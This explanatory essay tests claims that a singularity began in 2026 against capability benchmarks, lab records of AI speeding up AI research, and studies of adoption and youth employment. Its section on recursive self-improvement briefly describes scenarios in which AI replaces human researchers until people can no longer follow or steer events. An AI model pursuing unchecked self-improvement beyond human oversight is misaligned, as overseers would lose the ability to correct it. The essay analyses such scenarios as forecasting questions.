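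The AI 2027 team has since set out a slower path that it would prefer, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The delay would give people time to make AI safe and spread its power widely. Altman was grateful that people's habits would slow the transition, whereas this plan relies on governments to slow the technology itself.

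None of these writers expects self-improving AI to remake the economy within weeks. Altman's two interviews were only four weeks apart, so if he meant a classical singularity in July and late disruption in August, he contradicted himself only if AI would remake the economy that quickly. It would be easier to defend the claim that AI would do so within several years. If AI had been improving itself beyond human understanding since July 2026, and most offices still worked the same way in 2036, both AI 2027 and Altman would have to explain why.

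## What tests and laboratory records show about capability

If the world had entered a singularity of any kind by July 2026, AI should have been improving unusually fast, and AI itself should have been causing part of the improvement. Tests can measure how fast AI was improving, but evidence about the cause comes mostly from inside the laboratories, which choose how much to publish.

### AI's abilities in hours of human work

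METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, tracks progress by models' time horizons. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR collects a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The curve has this form:

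P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 32-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore only two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows the 80% horizon alongside the usual 50% one. These hours measure human work, and the model may need far less time.

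In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time of about 3.6 months comes from these tests. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks.

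The growth has sped up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four in 2024. A singularity in the mathematical sense would need the doubling time to keep shrinking towards zero. It has shrunk so far, but a few rough figures cannot show that it will continue to shrink.

Long time horizons are hard to measure. Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted METR's old tasks, leaving few that could distinguish a good model from a better one, and the 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, since some of those times are guesses for tasks nobody finished. The doubling time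 changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had passed the easier range by then.

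The most serious limit is that METR's original tasks all came from programming and AI research. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. Laboratories also improve models fastest on tasks that a computer can score automatically, which are also the easiest for testers to score. METR has therefore added some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas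 models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

### From test scores to paid work

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so a single odd result matters less. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released about two months earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so two months would normally have added a little over two points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later, which suggests the jump was not limited to Anthropic.

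Two records in one month don't establish a new trend, and a point on the index has no natural meaning outside it. The index also can't show whether all abilities are improving equally fast. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be sure.

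The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic value. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

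Unlike most test questions, each of these projects was work that somebody once thought worth paying for, and the agent has to deliver the whole job. But no client hired Fable 5.2 for any of them, so it did not have to find clients, win their trust or answer for mistakes. The index measures capability rather than adoption, and an agent could score 100% even if every client kept hiring people. Clients also could not simply hand over 41.3% of their freelance work. Unless they knew in advance which projects the agent would do well, they would have to check all of them and pay someone to redo almost three in five.

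The 2025 score is further evidence that some of the delay Altman blamed on inertia occurred because the technology was not ready. An agent that fails at 39 out of 40 projects gives clients little reason to change their habits. By November 2026 an agent could do two in five of the same projects, and inertia had become a more plausible explanation for why some clients still ignored it.

### What the laboratories count

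OpenAI's September measurements included how long its agents ran. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full day to the total.

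The number of experiments is a closer measure of research results. In August 2026, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. Agents took over so much troubleshooting that one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments. But very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these figures suggest, because the tasks agents do worst take up more of people's time as agents take over the rest.

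A better measure is how often agents finish the work that researchers give them. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports new estimates that OpenAI published on 18 November. In October, agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users. Researchers evidently still found the agents worth a lot of money, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were using up to $23,000 of computing a day.

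Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such records discredit forecasts built on time horizons. He takes an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, at 80% success, and finds it 133 times as long as the one in OpenAI's own data, which works out at about 12 minutes. The real gap is probably smaller. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measured 27 hours at 50% success, so its 80% horizon must be shorter. An 80% standard is also severe for everyday requests, since some are impossible. At a success rate near one half, the horizon in OpenAI's records appears to be two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27. That difference is still large enough that METR's figure can't be taken as the length of job an employer can hand over.

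Laboratories also report how much code they produce, but these figures are hard to interpret. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working from its code figures for the second quarter of 2026. One reader of Kwa's post pointed out that faster coding alone can raise output only so much. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's day, and every program also needs a fixed amount of thought about what to build. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day thinking and produce twice as much code. If code output grows by more than this, either AI has sped up the thinking as well or people are writing code they would not have bothered with before.

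### An outside estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted "well-specified tasks" when it introduced the finding, which makes the finding sound broader than it was.

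METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

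METR was less certain about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, which means AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

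Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR as implying that the redacted evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence, though METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

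### Helping researchers and replacing them

A laboratory can double its research speed without replacing any of its researchers with AI. On METR's central figures, Anthropic's research would fall to roughly 60% of its present speed without its AI models. Its researchers still choose what to work on, so the research would presumably soon stop without them.

The different senses of "singularity" require different amounts of this.

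| Sense | What AI must do in AI research | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's gradual period | Help people enough to speed it up noticeably | Probably met |
| Good's intelligence explosion | Replace people as the designers of better machines, and speed up each generation more than the last | Not met |
| Vinge's singularity | The same, until people can no longer follow or steer events | Not met |

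Kurzweil's version also needs people to merge with machines, which research records can't test.

Models that now help researchers could still come to replace them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But one doubling of the pace does not show that the gains compound. To show that, METR would have to find that models had raised the pace again in 2027 by more than computing power and staff could explain.

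### What ten thousand agents proved

The clearest evidence of how much agents can discover comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for about 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person 440 years at eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

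How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work that Buckmaster had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Their result is stronger than the agents' solution to the famous problem and came within three months of it.

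Even if every idea came from OpenAI's agents, the result would not establish recursive self-improvement, because people chose the problem and the proof does not make the next model better. The agents also had an advantage that AI researchers mostly lack, because a computer can check a proof with little computation. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the checker will identify its proof among the failures.

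Now suppose the agents propose 10,000 ways to train a better model, and ten of them work. The laboratory has to train models and compare them to find the ten, because no program can identify them by reading the proposals. If it has enough chips for 100 experiments and picks proposals at random, it has only about a 10% chance of trying at least one that works. Good judgement about which ideas deserve an experiment would greatly improve those odds, but METR found the models weakest at judgement.

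### The evidence in July and afterwards

When the July interview appeared, the public already had good evidence that AI was improving quickly. Cotra had reported the 12-hour horizon in March, and Epoch AI had found faster progress in programming and mathematics. Anthropic had described agents that could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, but it said that "closing the loop", when models build and train their successors, was still in the future and gave no date. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. An outsider could reasonably have accepted Altman's remark in its loose sense, but had no good reason to accept it in Good's or Vinge's sense.

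Altman was in a better position to judge. In June, weeks before the interview came out, OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its researchers, and the public did not learn this until September. But he could not have relied on the Navier–Stokes proof, the record scores of November or METR's study of Anthropic, because none of them existed yet.

Later evidence has strengthened the loose version of the claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, ten days before the podcast, had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central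 estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. These figures come from Altman's main competitor, so they support a claim about AI in general better than one about OpenAI.

The classical version has gained much less support. In October, three months after Altman said the singularity had begun, OpenAI's agents still could not finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's systems were therefore not designing their own successors in July.

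## What surveys, sales and job studies show about adoption

Altman's August remark was about customers and offices, so tests of AI models cannot confirm it. If he was right about inertia, many people should be using AI while few have changed how they work, and businesses should be keeping their old suppliers even when newcomers offer something better. Altman had made a similar complaint by early March. Maney quotes him telling an industry conference, "Looking at what's possible, it does feel sort of surprisingly slow." He was comparing adoption with what AI could do, but it does not look surprisingly slow when compared with the adoption of earlier technologies.

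### Half of American adults

The 49% figure that TechSpot set beside Altman's admission comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The earlier figure, 33%, is from the summer of 2024, so the rise took about 18 months, not two years. Pew also changed the question. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which would count someone who tried ChatGPT once and never went back. The 2026 figure seems to leave such people out, in which case the real increase was larger than 16 percentage points.

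Many of these users are occasional. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* puts daily users at 24% of adults, including 4% who use chatbots almost constantly. Another 25% use them several times a week or less. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work.

Chatbots reached 49% of adults a little over three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. TechSpot found that figure unimpressive beside the number of people who use the internet every day, but the internet has had three decades to spread, so its early years make a fairer comparison. According to the US Census Bureau, 18% of American households were online in 1997 and about 42% in 2000, seven years after the first widely popular web browser appeared. Home computers spread more slowly. The bureau found that 8% of households had one in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer,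 and 51% had one in 2000.

The bureau counted households and Pew counted adults, but that cannot explain so large a difference. Cost probably explains more of it. A family in 1984 had to buy a computer, but anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT for free. People can adopt a free tool quickly without reorganizing their work around it, which takes far more effort. So AI could spread faster than the computer or the internet and still fall short of Altman's expectation of disruption very soon after GPT-4.

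Firms have also adopted AI faster than they have seen productivity gains from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, conducted from late February to early April 2026. Two-thirds of the firms used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The share was 64% among the smallest firms and over 80% among those with 500 or more employees. Only 31% of the users, or about one in five of all the firms, had already seen productivity gains.

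French firms' adoption of AI can look high or low depending on how it is defined. Genre and Parpais counted firms that were only experimenting with AI as well as those that used it intensively. In June, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French finance ministry analysis, called firms' adoption "modest". Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, compared firms in twelve euro-area countries and found adoption markedly lower in France than elsewhere. Differences in firms' size and industry did not explain the gap.

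Use also varies greatly between occupations. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the share of Canadian workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025. Professional services, education, and finance and property employed a quarter of all workers but almost half of the users, so workers in those industries were nearly three times as likely to use generative AI as workers elsewhere. Only 7% of people with no more than a high-school diploma had used it in the previous year, compared with 37% of those with a degree.

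### Ten months to double the code

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a firm that has removed most reasons for reluctance to use AI. If reluctance were the main obstacle, AI should pay off quickly there. The firm sells software to other businesses and gives its programmers AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year. The official measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

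The firm reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may have caused only part of that increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about a 36% increase. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two other methods gave smaller and less certain estimates. The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

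Habit may explain why some developers started using AI late, but it does not explain why output rose only gradually after they started. A developer's output rose by only about 12% at first and took roughly nine months to double. The developers may have needed that time to learn to use the tools well.

The tools also improved during those months, because Anthropic released two much better coding models. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models but could not. When they ran the same test on a month with no model release, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases. So part of the ten-month wait may again have been time the technology needed to improve.

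Old software was another obstacle. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but the estimate for older ones was 12%, too small to distinguish from no effect. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, a bank that runs on twenty-year-old programs would probably gain less from the same tools, even if its programmers were keen to use them.

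The extra code then needed review. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, though defects can go unnoticed for months. The firm handled the extra code partly by having people check a smaller share of it, which a hospital may not be able to do with its own work.

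### From code to finished software

A pull request needs more work before it becomes a product that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the process further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

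| Output per developer | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work people still have to do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, shows what this implies:

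Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, X is the amount of code, and H is the human work of checking and releasing it. All three equal 1 before AI arrives. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code and human work stays the same, output rises by about 21%. With unlimited code and the same human work, output rises by only 26%. Even with unlimited code, doubling output would require about 59% more human work.

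Enthusiasm alone would not remove this limit, because even a programmer who has given up every old routine must still decide whether a program is ready for customers. Better AI might remove the limit by doing the checking too, and then H would no longer depend on people.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished work. The 30% understates the gain if each release now contains more improvements, and overstates it if developers are releasing things that nobody wants.

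### New apps and old suppliers

Altman had expected newcomers to take over the software business soon after GPT-4. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces and found a broad increase since mid-2025. The increase was sharp in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, milder on Google Play, and barely visible on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

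This is good evidence for part of what Altman said, because AI has made it easier to produce an app but not to win customers. It does not show that habit kept customers away, since the new apps may be poor or people may not have found the good ones yet. The researchers could not tell which, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience, which fits both explanations. The marketplaces also leave out most of the software that companies buy for their own use, where long contracts and stored records make switching harder.

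For business software, the share of customers who renew their contracts would be a more direct test than app downloads. But a high renewal rate would not show whether customers stayed out of habit, because switching was expensive, or because their supplier had added AI. Share prices are weaker evidence, since they can fall just because investors fear customers will leave.

Established suppliers can also adopt AI, so customers can get it without switching. Shopify, whose chief executive had expected an AI-native rival, has set effective use of AI as "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. The firm that He and colleagues studied has a core program dating from 2012, and its products now include AI features.

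The same firm shows that businesses can change suppliers quickly. Its usage records for Cursor, an AI coding tool, begin in February 2025. Its developers started using Anthropic's Claude Code that summer, and the firm dropped Cursor in February 2026. Programmers can presumably replace a coding tool more easily than an accounts department can move ten years of records, so Altman's remark that people keep "buying from the same company" fits some purchases much better than others.

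The revenue growth that surprised Altman is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to use AI, although an AI company's revenue could grow very fast without any new customers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, one firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

The price was still small compared with a programmer's salary, so cost can hardly have been the main obstacle at this firm. It might be an obstacle elsewhere, because the firm's spending on AI per pull request rose more than tenfold, and a company whose programmers work mostly on old code would get less for the same money.

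### Jobs for young workers

Widespread disruption should eventually affect employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such an effect in payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much AI could do or assist with their tasks, and found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

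Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. If hospitals hired many more young nurses, for example, the gap would widen even if nobody lost a job to AI.

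Several features of the gap suggest that AI is involved. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use AI mainly to assist. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap has also widened from 15% to 19% in a year, long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when the researchers allow for education, it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary for general readers, that they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

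Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France, where permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose work generative AI can most easily do or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

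Fewer workers were also leaving their jobs, which helps explain how hiring can fall without reducing headcount. Suppose 15 people leave a firm of 100 one year and it hires 15 replacements. If only 10 leave the next year and it hires 10, hiring has fallen by a third but the firm still employs 100 people. Nobody has lost a job, but the young people who would have filled the other five places are worse off.

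Canadian results give less support to an AI explanation. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) covered a Statistics Canada study published in November. The study found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI.

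In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono (2026) found only small, statistically insignificant declines for young workers in Norway. When they repeated the analysis as though generative AI had arrived earlier, they found larger "effects" for most age groups than with the true date. AI cannot have caused a decline before it was available, so at least part of the later decline probably continues an older trend. Their data go back to 2015, much further than the American payroll sample, which makes such trends easier to see.

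### Why the job studies disagree

None of the studies finds a general loss of jobs. They differ mainly over young workers, partly because they compare different things. A study that compares jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs can find a widening gap in youth employment even when the total is stable. A general fall in youth hiring suggests a cause that affects all jobs, such as a weak economy, though AI could still be making the fall worse in some of them.

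Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young Swedes are finding it harder to get AI-related jobs, while employment among older workers is rising. Job advertisements in Sweden have also fallen overall, but the researchers attribute this mainly to a weaker economy.

The American sample leaves out companies founded after January 2021, because it includes only firms that ADP could observe in every month from then to June 2026. Those newer companies are the most likely to have organised themselves around AI from the start, and they may hire far fewer young people or far more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may still not represent new businesses well.

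Remote work is a rival explanation. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. A beginner may learn less from colleagues who are rarely in the office. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after allowing for remote work. But the two causes are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out.

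Exposure also differs from use. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how researchers match occupations' exposure scores or AI usage to employment records. An exposure score shows which jobs AI could affect, so an accountant whose employer has never bought an AI tool gets the same score as one who uses it all day. If the firm without AI tools stops hiring, researchers relying on exposure scores may wrongly attribute that to AI.

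Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is also difficult, because firms choose whether to adopt it. The Banque de France (2026) found that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may have made those firms more successful, or successful firms may have had more money to spend on AI. A clear answer would require giving AI to a random selection of firms and withholding it from the rest, then checking whether the first group took business from the second. Otherwise a study might count the jobs gained at one firm and miss those lost at its competitor.

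Stable employment gives Altman's inertia explanation only limited support, because firms that respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners shrink only as fast as their existing staff leave. If 10% of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces half of them, it still has 95% of its workforce after the first year. The employment figures would change little even if its managers had completely changed their plans.

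### Habit, slow adjustment or an inadequate product

Three explanations for the economy's slow response to AI remain, and they imply different remedies. People may be keeping old habits even though a better tool is available. They may be willing to change but need time to learn, reorganise and check the results. Or the available products may not yet be worth changing for.

Surveys probably underestimate how much habit slows adoption, because people rarely give it as a reason. Six in ten Americans who did not use chatbots told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how to use them. Lack of interest may reflect habit, but it may also be a sensible judgement. About three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, and many of them are retired and have no office work to speed up.

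Only 21% of the non-users in Pew's survey thought it at least somewhat likely that they would use a chatbot in the next year. If all of them did, and nobody else started or stopped, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. That would be fast growth by historical standards, but two in five adults would still not use them.

Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next among Pew's non-users, and both are at least partly complaints about the product. Among French firms, the main obstacle, cited by 38%, was a lack of use cases, which is a different problem from knowing how to use AI and putting it off. Maney argued that new technologies catch on when they work reliably and people understand why they need them. The French answers suggest that many firms don't yet see why they need AI, though managers may also be overlooking uses that already exist.

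The programmer studies give the best evidence for slow adjustment. Programmers had tools that worked, and at the firm with the target they also had unlimited access and a direct instruction from management. They still took months to get most of the benefit, and review and release then limited how much the extra code helped. Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment, which suggests the firms also expect adjustment to be slow.

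A long pause in the release of new models would help separate the explanations. If output kept rising during the pause, people must have been learning and reorganising, but if it soon levelled off, the models had probably been the main limit. The firm that He and colleagues studied could not provide this test because its tools kept improving while its programmers gained experience. Habit would be the most likely obstacle where people had suitable tools, time and a clear benefit but still did not use the tools.

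Altman was right in August that the economy had changed more slowly than AI, but he overstated the role of habit. Programmers are among the most eager users of AI, and the time they need to learn the tools and to review and release their work explains the delay better than reluctance does. Habit may matter more in occupations where fewer people use AI, but so may the lack of a suitable product.
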